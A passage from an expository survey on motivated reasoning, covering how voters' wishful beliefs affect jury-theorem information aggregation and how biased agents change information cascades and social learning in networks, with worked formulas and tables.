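Other assumptions of the theorem fit motivated voters less well. The theorem's voters are Bayesian, so a voter's preferences affect how much evidence she requires but not how she reads it. A motivated voter also reacts too weakly to her signal. At q = 0.7 and w = 0.5, someone who wants A has odds on A of about 5.7 to 1 after a and 1.9 to 1 after b. She votes exactly like a Bayesian who thinks wrongly choosing B is 3.2 times as bad as wrongly choosing A and believes that signals are only 64 per cent accurate. The theorem does not cover voters who misjudge the accuracy of their signals, so it does not guarantee that the majority in the examples above is right. The majority is still right in those examples because an a signal always raises a voter's odds on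 A and her odds remain finite.

Voters must also know how preferences are distributed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that elections generally do not reach the fully informed outcome when this distribution is uncertain. Suppose that the camp for A has 40 per cent of voters and the camp for B has 10 per cent, or the reverse, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. If the unmotivated half votes sincerely, the larger camp wins in both states, so a large electorate is right half the time. The unmotivated voters cannot fix this on their own with any other strategy, because they would have to give more than 80 per cent of their votes to the correct side in both states, and their signals are only 70 per cent accurate.

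Members of the camps could solve this problem by using their signals, but at w = 0.9 they may not. A voter who wants A takes her own wish as a sign that the A camp is probably larger. In a large electorate, a tie then seems to her four times as likely if B is true as if A is true. Her odds of 13 to 1 on A outweigh this, so she ignores a b signal. Real voters have polls, but a polling error of a few points can exceed the margins this kind of offsetting depends on.

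Majority voting may fail to aggregate information even when preferences are known and monotone. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) models an election between candidates who differ in ideology and quality. Everyone prefers the better candidate if the difference in quality is large, but voters follow their ideologies if it is small. A tie suggests that the candidates are similar in quality, so in a large election people vote by ideology and ignore their signals. If the prior chance of a small difference is at least one third, the electorate can fail to choose the better candidate even when the difference is large. This problem does not arise for motivated voters in the two-state model, because they always agree on what they would want if they knew the truth. It would arise if they also differed in their values, as voters in most electorates do.

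### Why a voter would want an answer to be true

The size of the camps has so far been an assumption. Several models instead derive it from anticipatory utility, the pleasure or anxiety people feel when they think about the future. A voter can do little about a policy she expects to dislike, but she can come to believe that the facts make it unnecessary or less harmful.

In Le Yaouanq's *A model of voting with motivated beliefs* (2023), people form beliefs that improve their view of the coming political outcome. They tend to deny scientific arguments for policies that run against their interests. Someone who would lose from a carbon tax, for example, has a reason to doubt that emissions do much harm. Under certain conditions, factual beliefs then align with political positions, so differences in interests produce opposing camps that seem to disagree about science. Denial is greatest in societies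 where policy is least likely to depend on the facts.

*Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (Denter, 2025) analyses a case in which voters may all want the same answer to be true. Climate change is either mild or severe. Severe change lowers everyone's welfare by Δ whatever the government does, and lowers it further if the government doesn't adopt a strong policy. Adopting that policy when climate change is mild costs 1. Two politicians who know the truth choose their platforms to win votes. Voters receive noisy signals and can choose how informative to consider them.

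If Δ exceeds 1, voters feel better believing that climate change is mild, whichever policy they expect. They dismiss every bad signal as noise and treat every good one as conclusive. A majority then supports the weaker policy regardless of the facts, and both politicians offer it even when they know that climate change is severe.

If Δ is below 1, what voters want to believe depends on what they expect the government to do. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and a voter is sure the government will choose the strong policy. Believing climate change is severe lowers her anticipatory utility by 0.5, while believing it is mild lowers it by 1, because the policy would be a waste. So she prefers to believe it is severe. If she expects the weaker policy instead, severe climate change is more frightening than mild, and she denies it. In one equilibrium, therefore, voters trust politicians and accept their own signals,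 and politicians choose the right policy. In another, voters distrust politicians and deny that climate change is severe, and politicians do nothing, which confirms the distrust.

Denter reports that trust in government and performance on climate policy are positively correlated across 19 countries. This is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the sample is very small and the data do not measure how people interpreted evidence. Countries with trusted governments may also be better at carrying out any policy.

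The economist Roland Bénabou had earlier described a similar feedback in a model of groupthink in organisations. When colleagues ignore a warning, they make the bad outcome worse for everyone. An employee who accepts the warning then has more to dread and less chance of preventing it, so she has a stronger reason to ignore it too. Denial therefore spreads even without pressure to conform. If colleagues' optimism instead helped the group, for instance by keeping them working on a shared project, the truth would be easier to face and denial would spread less easily.

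### The price of a false belief

Self-deception does harm when people act on it. A patient who denies her symptoms may miss the chance of treatment, but a voter who denies a fact suffers for it only if her vote changes the result, which becomes less likely as the electorate grows. If everyone else were equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie would be about 8 per cent among 100 other voters and 0.08 per cent among a million. If each instead votes for one side with probability 55 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent among 100 and roughly 1 in 6,000 among 1,000.

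A voter can therefore adopt a comforting belief about public policy with almost no consequence for herself, and w may be larger in a national election than on a committee. Denter's main model goes further and assumes that self-deception carries no penalty. In an extension with a penalty, inaction remains the only equilibrium if the penalty is small enough. Heese makes the related argument that only precise evidence could change the mind of a voter with a strong initial leaning, and that in a large electorate such evidence is not worth her effort to obtain.

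The usual reasoning about large electorates adds voters while holding everything else fixed, so it fails if w rises with the number of voters. When q = 0.7, the signals of people who vote on their beliefs alone stop affecting their votes once w exceeds 0.29. Thaler's estimate of 0.09 came from participants with a bonus at stake, so w could conceivably be three times as high when people have nothing personal at stake, though no experiment described so far measures this.

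Voters who reason about a tie are much less vulnerable. In the group of 101 people who all want A, raising w from 0.9 to 0.999 reduces the chance of correctly choosing B only slightly, from above 99.9 per cent to about 99.8 per cent. The evidence in a tie grows exponentially with the number of voters, so w would have to approach 1 exponentially fast to cancel it.

However, someone who believes what she likes because her vote hardly matters is unlikely to cast that vote as if it decided the election. In Denter's model, voters are too numerous for any one of them to be decisive, and they vote sincerely on their distorted beliefs. If large electorates do encourage self-deception, the camp condition describes them better than the equilibria in which everyone votes as if their vote would break a tie.

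### Divergent beliefs and dulled responses

Wanting a particular answer to be true makes voters disagree with one another and respond less to evidence. Little and colleagues separate the two effects in an election model in which voters judge an incumbent by her performance. The incumbent decides how much effort to make, and voters see a noisy measure of the result. Voters also want to think well of politicians they like.

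In the simplest version, voter j concludes that the incumbent's quality is

α₀ + α₁a_j + β(s − ê),

where a_j is how much the voter likes her, s is her observed performance and ê is the effort voters expected. A larger α₁ means more divergence between voters who like her and voters who don't. A smaller β means desensitisation, a weaker response to performance.

A motive can produce divergence without desensitisation. Suppose each voter wants the highest possible opinion of a politician he likes and the lowest possible opinion of one he dislikes. His conclusion is then the Bayesian estimate plus or minus a fixed amount. Supporters and opponents disagree, but an improvement in performance that raises the Bayesian estimate by one unit also raises both groups' conclusions by one unit. If each voter instead wants his estimate to match how much he likes the politician, as in the case worked out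 earlier, and puts a weight of one half on that wish, the same improvement raises his conclusion by only half a unit.

Desensitisation always reduces the incumbent's effort, because good work wins her fewer additional votes. Divergence can reduce or increase it. The median voter decides the election, so divergence has no effect on effort if that voter is neutral. If the median voter likes an incumbent who is otherwise behind, greater divergence makes the race closer and gives her more reason to work. If he likes an incumbent who is already ahead, greater divergence makes her safer and she works less. Little and colleagues conclude that the harm to accountability generally comes from desensitisation rather than divergence.

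They also warn against inferring this harm from election results. Motivated reasoning always weakens the relationship between performance and vote share, but this does not necessarily mean that politicians have less incentive to perform. For example, a few unresponsive voters at either extreme flatten the relationship without affecting the median voter. The model can also be rewritten with Bayesian voters who have different preferences or information, so voting data alone cannot show that motivated reasoning is responsible.

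The distinction partly applies to the choice between A and B. Two opposing camps of 45 per cent each cancel out, and the remaining 10 per cent of voters would lead a large enough electorate to the correct answer. But at q = 0.7 the correct side receives only 52 per cent of the vote, so a majority of 101 such voters is right about 66 per cent of the time, less often than one sincere voter. This loss comes entirely from people ignoring their signals. In the 40/10/50 electorate, which answer people want also matters, because the same number of unresponsive voters, split 25 to 25, would leave the majority right in both states.

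## Choosing in sequence when people favour their own signal

Motivated reasoning cannot raise the average accuracy of a vote, but it can make people more accurate when they choose one after another. In the restaurant queue, a Bayesian who joins the crowd conceals her signal from the customers behind her. A bias that made her trust her own signal for longer would make her own choice less accurate but help them. Acharya and colleagues calculate this benefit for the case where all customers want their own signals to be right. In a long queue, the benefit grows as w, the weight on motivation, rises towards one half, but disappears when w reaches one half.

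### The lead that starts a cascade

The queue works as before, with signals of accuracy p in both states, except that all customers now have the same w and know that they do. Each customer works out what a Bayesian would believe given her signal and the earlier choices, then averages that belief with her wish.

Suppose a customer has signal a, but the earlier choices reveal k more b signals than a signals. Her own signal cancels one of these, so the evidence favours B by k − 1 signals. Let r stand for p/(1 − p), the factor by which one signal changes the odds. A Bayesian would give A a probability of 1/(1 + r^(k − 1)), and the motivated customer gives it

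w + (1 − w) / (1 + r^(k − 1)).

She abandons A when this falls below one half, which happens when r^(k − 1) exceeds 1/(1 − 2w). The smallest whole number k that satisfies this condition is

k*(w) = ⌊−log(1 − 2w) / log r⌋ + 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The same threshold applies to customers with b signals, so a cascade starts when either restaurant's lead reaches k*.

For Bayesians, the logarithm in the numerator is zero and k* is 2. At p = 0.7 and w = 0.3, a customer whose signal contradicts a lead of two gives the restaurant her signal favours a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, so she chooses it. Against a lead of three, that probability falls to about 0.41, and she chooses the other restaurant.

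Because k* is a whole number, small changes in w often leave it unchanged. It rises from 2 to 3 when w reaches (p − ½)/p, which is 0.29 when signals are 70 per cent accurate and 0.17 when they are 60 per cent accurate. If w were 0.09, the value that Thaler's experiment implied, k* would stay at 2 unless signals were less than about 55 per cent accurate.

### Which way the cascade goes

Until a cascade starts, everyone follows her own signal, so each choice raises the better restaurant's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p. The lead is a random walk that starts at zero and stops at k* or −k*, like the winnings of a gambler who plays until he has won or lost a fixed sum.

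The chance of a correct cascade follows from pairing each sequence of signals with its mirror image, in which every a becomes b and every b becomes a. If A is better, a sequence that ends with a lead of k* for A contains k* more a signals than b signals, so it is r^k* times as likely as its mirror image, which ends with the same lead for B. Correct cascades are therefore r^k* times as likely as wrong ones. One or the other eventually starts with probability 1, so the chance of a correct cascade is

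φ = p^k* / [p^k* + (1 − p)^k*].

Each choice raises the better restaurant's lead by 2p − 1 on average. When the walk stops, the average lead is k*φ − k*(1 − φ) = k*(2φ − 1). The expected number of choices before a cascade is therefore k*(2φ − 1)/(2p − 1). The table gives the results for p = 0.7.

| Weight on motivation, w | Lead that starts a cascade, k* | Chance that the cascade is correct | Average number of choices before it |
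|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 0.49 | 6 | 99.4% | 14.8 |
| 0.5 or more | none | no cascade | unlimited |

In an endless queue, the customers before the cascade are a negligible share of the total, so the third column also shows the long-run share of correct choices. When w is one half or more, customers always follow their own signals, and 70 per cent of them choose correctly.

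Motivation makes cascades more reliable but no harder to break. At any k*, one public signal for the other restaurant is still enough to break a cascade, and a new one then forms. If the old cascade was wrong, the new one is correct 59 per cent of the time when k* is 2 and 57 per cent when it is 3. If the old cascade was correct, the misleading public signal sends the queue to the worse restaurant about 5 per cent of the time when k* is 2 and less than 1 per cent when it is 3.

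### A large effect from breaking ties

The figure of 84.5 per cent for Bayesians depends on Acharya and colleagues' assumption that indifferent customers follow their own signals. In the original 1992 model they toss a coin, and the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the chance of a correct cascade under that rule as

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which is only 75.3 per cent at p = 0.7. The coin does damage because the second customer may have had a b signal and gone to A by chance. The third customer knows this, but two choices of A still outweigh one b signal, so she goes to A as well. The resulting cascade can rest on a single a signal that a b signal had already cancelled.

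If w is positive, a customer whose signal contradicts a lead of one assigns probability w + (1 − w)/2 to the restaurant her signal favours being better. This is above one half, so she follows her signal instead of tossing a coin. Even the slightest motivation therefore makes long-run accuracy 9 percentage points higher than among Bayesians who toss coins when indifferent, but no higher than among Bayesians who follow their signals when indifferent. Raising w to 0.3 adds another 8 points.

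Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar point with a single biased person. Suppose that only the second customer slightly overrates her signal, and everyone else knows its true accuracy. She never tosses a coin, so her choice reveals her signal exactly. On average, this improves the decisions of everyone from the third customer onwards.

A slight push in the other direction lowers accuracy. If the first customer's signal is a little more accurate than everyone else's, the second customer defers to her instead of being indifferent, and so do all the later customers. The queue then relies on one signal and is right about 70 per cent of the time. A Bayesian herd's long-run accuracy can therefore be 70, 75 or 84 per cent depending on tiny differences in whom people trust, even when the signals are of practically the same quality.

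### Who pays and who gains

Suppose the first two customers have gone to A. A third customer would be right 84.5 per cent of the time if she copied them and 70 per cent of the time if she followed her own signal. A motivated customer with w = 0.3 follows her own signal. When it is b, she goes to B because she believes B is better with a probability of 51 per cent, although the actual probability is only 30 per cent.

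Her choice lets later customers infer her signal. Comparing customers by their place in the queue shows how the costs and benefits fall.

| Place in the queue | Correct if w = 0 (k* = 2) | Correct if w = 0.3 (k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Third | 78.4% | 70.0% |
| Fourth | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Fifth | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Sixth | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| Tenth | 84.0% | 89.1% |
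| Twentieth | 84.5% | 92.3% |

Only the third and fifth customers lose, and everyone from the sixth onwards gains. The later customers are just as motivated as the earlier ones, but they do better because the lead that persuades them contains more evidence than the lead that would persuade Bayesians.

This also explains why the result differs from the one for juries. Jurors all receive the same payoff from a verdict, so a strategy that harms one of them harms all. In the queue, the third customer can lose by favouring her own signal while the twentieth gains from the information her choice reveals. In the Bayesian equilibrium she ignores that benefit to others, and motivated reasoning happens to partly correct for this.

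### A queue of twenty

With a finite number of customers, the early losses no longer disappear from the average. Everyone who chooses before the cascade is right with probability p, and everyone in the cascade is right with probability φ. At k* = 3 and p = 0.7, an average of 6.4 out of 20 customers choose before the cascade, so a rough estimate of the average accuracy is

0.32 × 0.7 + 0.68 × 0.927 = 0.854.

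The estimate becomes too pessimistic as k* rises, because some queues end before a cascade can start. If the lead would need thirty choices to reach k*, the formula counts thirty customers choosing at 70 per cent accuracy, although there are only twenty. Following the random walk step by step and stopping it after the twentieth customer gives the exact figures.

| k* | Range of w | Rough estimate | Exact average accuracy | Queues in which nobody herds |
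|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.29 | 82.0% | 82.0% | below 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.29 to 0.41 | 85.4% | 85.5% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.41 to 0.46 | 84.2% | 84.7% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.46 to 0.48 | 81.2% | 82.6% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.48 to 0.49 | 77.6% | 80.1% | 23% |
| none | 0.5 or more | 70.0% | 70.0% | 100% |

Twenty customers do best with a w of about 0.3 to 0.4. A w of 0.49 makes an endless queue almost infallible, but twenty customers would do slightly worse with it than Bayesians, because gathering the evidence takes up most of the queue and leaves few customers to use it.

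The best weight rises with group size. At p = 0.7, a threshold of 2 is best for groups of up to nine, 3 is best from ten, and 4 from 25. Acharya and colleagues prove that, for groups of at least four, the highest optimal w is always below one half and never falls as the group grows. They also prove that the optimal weights approach one half in very large groups. In a queue of 1,000, average accuracy is about 84.4 per cent at k* = 2 and 98.9 per cent at k* = 6.

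They also compare how quickly cascades start with how quickly average accuracy approaches its limit. The probability that no cascade has started is multiplied by roughly 4p(1 − p)cos²(π/2k*) with every two customers. At p = 0.7, this factor is 0.42 for k* = 2 and 0.78 for k* = 6, so cascades take longer to start among motivated customers but still start fairly soon. Average accuracy approaches its limit much more slowly. In a group of N, the shortfall is proportional to 1/N because additional customers dilute the early mistakes without undoing them. This rate is the same for every w below one half, but the shortfall is almost nine times as large at k* = 6 as at k* = 2.

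Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, looked for the behaviour that maximises the total welfare of everyone in the sequence when later people's welfare counts for somewhat less. They found that people should still herd, but less readily than they do when each considers only her own welfare. A moderate w also makes customers herd less readily.

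### Is the collapse at one half real?

Accuracy drops abruptly when w reaches one half. In a queue of 1,000 with p = 0.7, customers with w = 0.4999 need a lead of 12, which takes about 30 choices on average to develop, and about 99 per cent of all choices are correct. At w = 0.5, 70 per cent of choices are correct.

The drop occurs because the weighted average keeps a customer's belief in the restaurant her own signal favours from falling below w. When w is one half, she won't change her mind however many customers choose the other restaurant.

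A different way of modelling the same wish has no such floor. Suppose that it adds a constant δ to the log odds on the state her signal favours, as if she had received some extra evidence for it. This is close to Little's approach, in which a wish tilts the prior. The result is a derivation that follows the steps above, not one that Acharya and colleagues report. A customer with signal a who faces a lead of k for B now has log odds on A of

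δ − (k − 1) log r.

She abandons A when this is negative, so the threshold is

k* = ⌊δ / log r⌋ + 2.

This is finite for every finite δ. In an infinite sequence of people, a cascade always starts, and it is more likely to be correct when motivation is stronger.

The two rules are indistinguishable for w below one half, because setting δ = −log(1 − 2w) gives the same threshold. At w = 0.3 the wish counts as much as evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.5, at w = 0.45 by 10, and at w = 0.49 by 50. A weight of one half corresponds to infinitely strong evidence. The sudden collapse therefore depends on the weighted average, but the formula for correct cascades does not.

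The order of reasoning matters here too, as it did for voters. If a customer averaged her wish into the belief she held after seeing her own signal, and only then updated on the crowd by Bayes' rule, her odds would stay finite for any w below 1. At p = 0.7, the threshold would then be 3 at w = 0.5 and 5 at w = 0.9, and the cascade would be correct 92.7 and 98.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Acharya and colleagues instead assume that the wish comes in last, which is more natural for a customer who can see the crowd while she decides. But if Kunda is right that people usually give up a conclusion they can no longer defend, few would hold out however large the crowd became.

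Too much motivation can still harm a finite group under the log-odds rule, though the harm grows gradually. As δ grows, the average accuracy of twenty customers falls from 85.5 per cent at k* = 3 to 80.1 per cent at k* = 6, and eventually to 70 per cent, because nobody in a queue of twenty can see a lead of 20.

### Thinking too little of other people's evidence

People can also give the crowd too little weight because they underrate its information. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) call this condescension in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*. Their customers interpret their own signals correctly and follow Bayes' rule, but believe everyone else's signals are less informative than they really are. By contrast, Acharya and colleagues' customers know how informative other people's signals are but still resist them.

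In the queue with two possible signals, the effects are much the same. Suppose that all signals are 70 per cent accurate but everyone believes that other people's are only 60 per cent accurate. Each inferred signal multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a customer's own signal multiplies them by 2.33. A lead of two multiplies the odds by only 2.25, so she follows her own signal against a lead of two but defers to a lead of three. The chance of a correct cascade is 92.7 per cent, as it was with w = 0.3. If everyone instead believed that other people's signals were 71 per cent accurate, the second customer would defer to the first, and the whole queue would follow the first customer's signal.

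Arieli and colleagues study a case with unbounded signals. Wrong herds among correctly informed Bayesians then always break eventually, but this can take so long that the expected number of mistakes is infinite. Learning is called efficient if that expected number is finite.

Whether learning is efficient depends on how rare very strong signals are. Suppose that, for small x, the chance of getting a signal that on its own puts an option's probability below x is roughly proportional to x^α. A larger α means that strong signals are rarer. Among Bayesians who know α, learning is efficient only if α is below 1. Now suppose people think that the exponent for everyone else's signals is α̃. Arieli and colleagues prove that, if α̃ differs from α, learning is efficient exactly when α̃ exceeds α by less than 1.

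The reason lies in how quickly people lose the willingness to break a herd. After n people in a row have made the same choice, the next person thinks the herd is wrong with a probability of roughly n^(−1/α̃). She breaks it only if her signal is strong enough to overcome that. Her chance of receiving such a signal is roughly

- n^(−α/α̃) if the herd is wrong, and
- n^(−(α + 1)/α̃) if the herd is right, since strong signals for the worse option are rarer.

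If these chances add up to infinity over the whole sequence, somebody is certain to break the herd, but if the sum is finite, the herd may last for ever. A sum of terms n^(−c) is finite only when c is greater than 1.

In these examples, α = 1. With mild condescension, say α̃ = 1.5, the exponents are −2/3 for a wrong herd and −4/3 for a right one, so wrong herds always break and right ones can last. If α̃ = 2, the exponents are −1/2 and −1, so right herds always break too, and people keep choosing both options forever. If people overrate one another, with α̃ = 0.5, the exponents are −2 and −4, and a wrong herd can last forever even though signals are unbounded.

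So too much condescension causes endless wavering, much as a w of one half does. But in the two-signal queue, people stop herding altogether only if they think everyone else's signals are worthless. With unbounded signals, they can think others are quite well informed and still break every correct herd, because someone eventually receives a strong enough misleading signal.

It is hard to get the same benefit from people without a bias. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) models a planner who sees all earlier choices, decides what to reveal to each person and can offer a payment for choosing one of the options. If α is at least 1 in this model, no policy of revealing or hiding earlier choices makes learning efficient. A rational person who gets precise information ignores her own signal, so the planner learns little from her choice, but she makes more mistakes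 if the information is vague.

Hiding choices can still help. In one of their examples, nearly all signals are right two thirds of the time, and the rest are conclusive. The first choice is then slightly more informative than an ordinary signal, so everyone copies it unless a conclusive signal shows it is wrong. If the planner hides the first choice from the second person, the third sees two independent choices, and the chance of a wrong herd falls from about 33 to about 26 per cent.

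Payments can make learning efficient, but only if the planner is prepared to offer subsidies almost as large as the value of a correct choice, with no limit on how often. The planner would subsidise the unpopular option when the herd seems most secure. Few people would have a strong enough signal against the herd to take the money, so the expected total cost can be as small as the planner likes. A planner who could dictate how people respond to their signals would need no payments and could have them act as if they were mildly condescending.

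### A few people who never follow the crowd

In the models so far, everyone has the same bias. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, consider groups in which most people are rational and a minority, whom they call entrepreneurs, are overconfident about their own information. Entrepreneurs reveal their signals by ignoring the herd, but they make more mistakes and drop out of the population more often. The best proportion of entrepreneurs balances the information they reveal against these losses, and it depends on the size of the group, the degree of overconfidence and the accuracy of the signals. Bernardo and Welch wanted to explain how overconfidence can survive even though it harms the people who have it, and their explanation is that a group with some entrepreneurs may do better than a group without any.

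In a mixed group, extreme stubbornness can be more useful than moderate stubbornness. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) points out that if entrepreneurs still give the crowd some weight, a large enough lead for one option makes them ignore their own signals too, and a wrong cascade can last. If they follow only their own signals, their choices keep adding evidence and the rest of the group can eventually learn the truth. A customer with w of one half or more also follows only their own signal. A queue made up entirely of such customers learns nothing, but a few of them among Bayesians can prevent a permanent mistake.

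Peres and colleagues also calculate how many stubborn people are needed. Unlike Bernardo and Welch, they don't assume that later people can tell who is stubborn. Each person follows only her own signal with some probability, and otherwise acts as a Bayesian who knows these probabilities. For the person in position t, the best probability and the resulting chance of a mistake both fall in proportion to 1/t. For signals that are 70 per cent accurate, their formula gives a probability of about 24/t and an error rate of about 7/t, so the thousandth person should ignore the others about 2.4 per cent of the time and would be wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. The probability must fall because people who ignore the others are wrong 30 per cent of the time, but if it falls much faster, the group runs out of new evidence.

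How motivation varies across customers therefore matters more than its average. In a queue with 70 per cent accurate signals, a w of 0.09 for everyone, which would fit Thaler's result, leaves k* at 2 and long-run accuracy at 84.5 per cent. If instead 9 per cent of customers always follow their own signals and the rest are Bayesian, the average w is the same, but the Bayesians eventually learn the truth and long-run accuracy is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.7, or about 97 per cent. The Bayesians would have to know that stubborn customers exist. Learning would also be slow, because about one customer in 16 would break away from a wrong herd and one in 37 from a right one, and it takes many choices to tell those rates apart.

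## Choosing in sequence when people reject unwelcome evidence from others

Someone who wants a particular answer to be true resists the crowd only when it contradicts that answer, whereas a customer who wants her own signal to be right resists the crowd whichever restaurant it favours. In Cremin's model, a share β of the people choosing in sequence are Bayesian, and the rest are evenly split between wanting A and wanting B. Everyone knows these shares, but nobody can tell which answer an earlier person wanted.

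As before, motivated people tilt the social belief towards the state they want, by an amount that depends on s. If the social belief gives the other state a probability above R, they ignore it and rely on their own signals, which they weigh correctly.

The model also lets people see different sets of earlier choices. By Cremin's definition, learning occurs if the probability that a Bayesian in the nth position would choose correctly approaches 1 as n grows. There is consensus if everyone eventually makes the same choice. Learning and consensus normally occur together among Bayesians with unbounded signals, but they cannot both occur when people reject unwelcome evidence.

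### A line in which each person sees one other

Suppose each person sees only the choice of the person just before her. In Cremin's example, a signal is a number x between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of state A given that signal alone. Its density is 2x if the state is A and 2(1 − x) if the state is B. Someone who relies on one signal is right 75 per cent of the time. The signals are unbounded because x can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, though extreme values are rare.

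Take a Bayesian whose predecessor chooses correctly with probability α. If the predecessor chose A, she also chooses A unless her own signal is below 1 − α. If he chose B, she chooses A only if her signal is above α. When the state is A, she therefore makes a mistake with probability

α(1 − α)² + (1 − α)α² = α(1 − α).

Her chance of a mistake is always smaller than her predecessor's, which was 1 − α. In a line of Bayesians, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero, and the hundredth person is right about 99 per cent of the time.

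Suppose that everyone is motivated and s = 0, so rejection is the only bias. At R = 0.7, the first choice is already above the threshold because it is right 75 per cent of the time. The second person therefore rejects it if she wants the other answer, as half of all people do. From then on, each person uses her own signal and, half the time, her predecessor's choice as well. On average, each choice draws on the signals of only two people, however long the line is.

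At R = 0.9 people accept their predecessors' choices until the seventh place, where the evidence first passes the threshold. Half of the people in that place ignore it, so the eighth person sees a much less reliable choice than the seventh did. Reliability then rises again and drops sharply five places later. The table, calculated from Cremin's formulas, shows how often a Bayesian in a given place would be right.

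| Place in the line | No rejection | R = 0.7 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.8% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 8 | 91.8% | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| 12 | 94.0% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| 13 | 94.3% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.1% | 83.6% | 89.4% |

The motivated people themselves do somewhat worse, with their choices settling at about 79 per cent correct at R = 0.7. The endless cycle at R = 0.9 depends on the fixed order of the line. Cremin finds that if each person instead sees one randomly chosen predecessor, accuracy rises smoothly but very slowly to about 91 per cent and stays there.

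A small minority of motivated people is enough to keep a Bayesian's accuracy below 100 per cent, however long the line gets. At R = 0.7, accuracy settles at 91.7 per cent if one person in ten is motivated and at 96.8 per cent if one in a hundred is. Cutting the share of motivated people from 10 to 1 per cent removes only about 60 per cent of the Bayesian's mistakes, because information from people much earlier in the line has to pass through everyone in between.

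### Why indirect evidence no longer suffices

The line matters because it is nearly the least connected network in which Bayesians can learn. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, studied which networks allow learning when people see only some of the earlier choices. With unbounded signals, people learn as long as no finite group remains the only source of information for infinitely many later people. This condition holds if each person sees only their immediate predecessor or one random predecessor, but fails if everybody sees only the first ten people.

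Acemoglu and colleagues base their proof on an "improvement principle." A person can always do as well as someone she observes by copying him, and she does slightly better if she chooses differently when her own signal is strong enough. These improvements add up along chains of people who each observe someone earlier, as long as people still make mistakes.

When people reject unwelcome evidence from others, they interrupt the flow of information along the sequence. A person can improve on her predecessor's choice, but he may have ignored nearly all the evidence available to him. Even if she knew that he wanted B and had seen strong evidence for A from others, she could learn only about his own signal from his choice.

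Cremin's main theorem is that if any positive share of people is motivated, learning requires people later in the sequence to observe more and more others directly. More precisely, for every number K, the probability that the nth person sees fewer than K earlier choices must approach zero as n grows. This holds even if 99.9 per cent of people are Bayesian.

The proof supposes that learning occurs although people never see more than M others. If nearly everyone could choose correctly, their social beliefs would almost always have to be stronger than R, since with weaker ones a misleading private signal would too often lead them astray. But evidence stronger than R is exactly what people who want the other answer reject. Each of the M people observed wants the other answer with probability (1 − β)/2, independently of the rest. So the chance that all of them have rejected what they saw is close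 to

[(1 − β)/2]^M.

In that case their choices contain at most M private signals. Let α_M be the accuracy of a Bayesian who sees M such people and knows that they all rejected their evidence. It is below 1, because finitely many signals can mislead. Overall accuracy therefore cannot rise much above

1 − [(1 − β)/2]^M × (1 − α_M),

which contradicts the assumption that it approaches 1. The full proof also has to deal with people who observe someone from very far back, but the idea is the same.

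The theorem rules out near-certainty, but accuracy can still be high. If everyone is motivated and each person sees ten others, all ten reject their evidence less than one time in a thousand, and even then their ten separate signals are usually a good guide. The damage is large when people see one or two others but can be negligible when they see dozens.

The failure of learning may also affect very few people. Cremin describes a network in which the people in places 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on form a line. Each of them sees only the previous member of the line, while everyone else sees all the earlier members of the line. Learning fails for the people in the line, but with suitable signals everyone else learns, which is almost the whole population. Cremin compares the line to a group of influencers.

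Rejection can even make a line more useful to people outside it. Suppose outsiders see every fifth person in the line with R = 0.9, starting with the eighth. Each of these people is right about 86 per cent of the time, and their choices are only weakly related because a rejection may have occurred between any two of them. An outsider who sees enough of them can follow the majority and be practically certain of the truth, much as in Condorcet's theorem. In a line of Bayesians with bounded signals, by contrast, everyone eventually copies the person in front, so an outsider who surveys a thousand people may learn hardly more than from the first few choices.

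### When everyone sees all the earlier choices

Rejection does not destroy information in the restaurant queue, because customers see every earlier choice. A customer who distrusts her predecessor can still look at the choices made before his. If signals are bounded, rejection can also prevent the cascade that would stop Bayesians from learning.

Suppose all customers are motivated, with s = 0 and R = 0.75, and signals are 60 per cent accurate. When restaurant A leads by two, the social belief in A is 0.69, which outweighs a b signal. Because this belief is below R, even customers who want B to be better accept it. Customers therefore choose as Bayesians would, and the herd is right 69 per cent of the time.

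If signals are 80 per cent accurate, a lead of two for A gives a social belief of 0.94. Customers who want A follow the crowd, but those who want B reject the evidence and follow their own signals. As a result, 10 per cent of customers choose B if A is better, and 40 per cent do if the crowd is wrong. Later customers who watch for long enough can tell these rates apart, so a Bayesian among them would become almost certain which restaurant is better.

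Cremin calls signals nonstationary if they keep choices informative at every social belief short of certainty, and he proves that learning occurs in the full queue whenever signals have this property. All unbounded signals are nonstationary, and so are bounded ones that are strong enough relative to R. When s = 0 and there are only two possible signals, R only has to be below their accuracy. People who ignore the crowd play the same role as those in Acemoglu and colleagues' networks who see so few others that they have to use their own signals. Those networks are exceptions to the rule that Bayesians with bounded signals do not learn.

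The theorem also holds in networks where people see only part of the past, provided that they see an ever larger number of people whose own sources they can also see. Knowing what someone saw makes it possible to work out how far their choice reflects their private signal. Seeing only the most recent people, even a slowly growing number of them, does not meet this condition, because most of what those people saw is out of view. Cremin suggests that social media may come close to meeting it, because friends' friends are often friends too and old posts stay visible.

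Lobel (2009), in *Social Networks*, found a similar contrast among rational people with different preferences. Greater diversity helps them learn when they see the whole history and hinders them when each sees a single neighbour. In both models, differences between people keep some from joining the herd but also make any one person's choice harder to interpret.

### Learning without agreement

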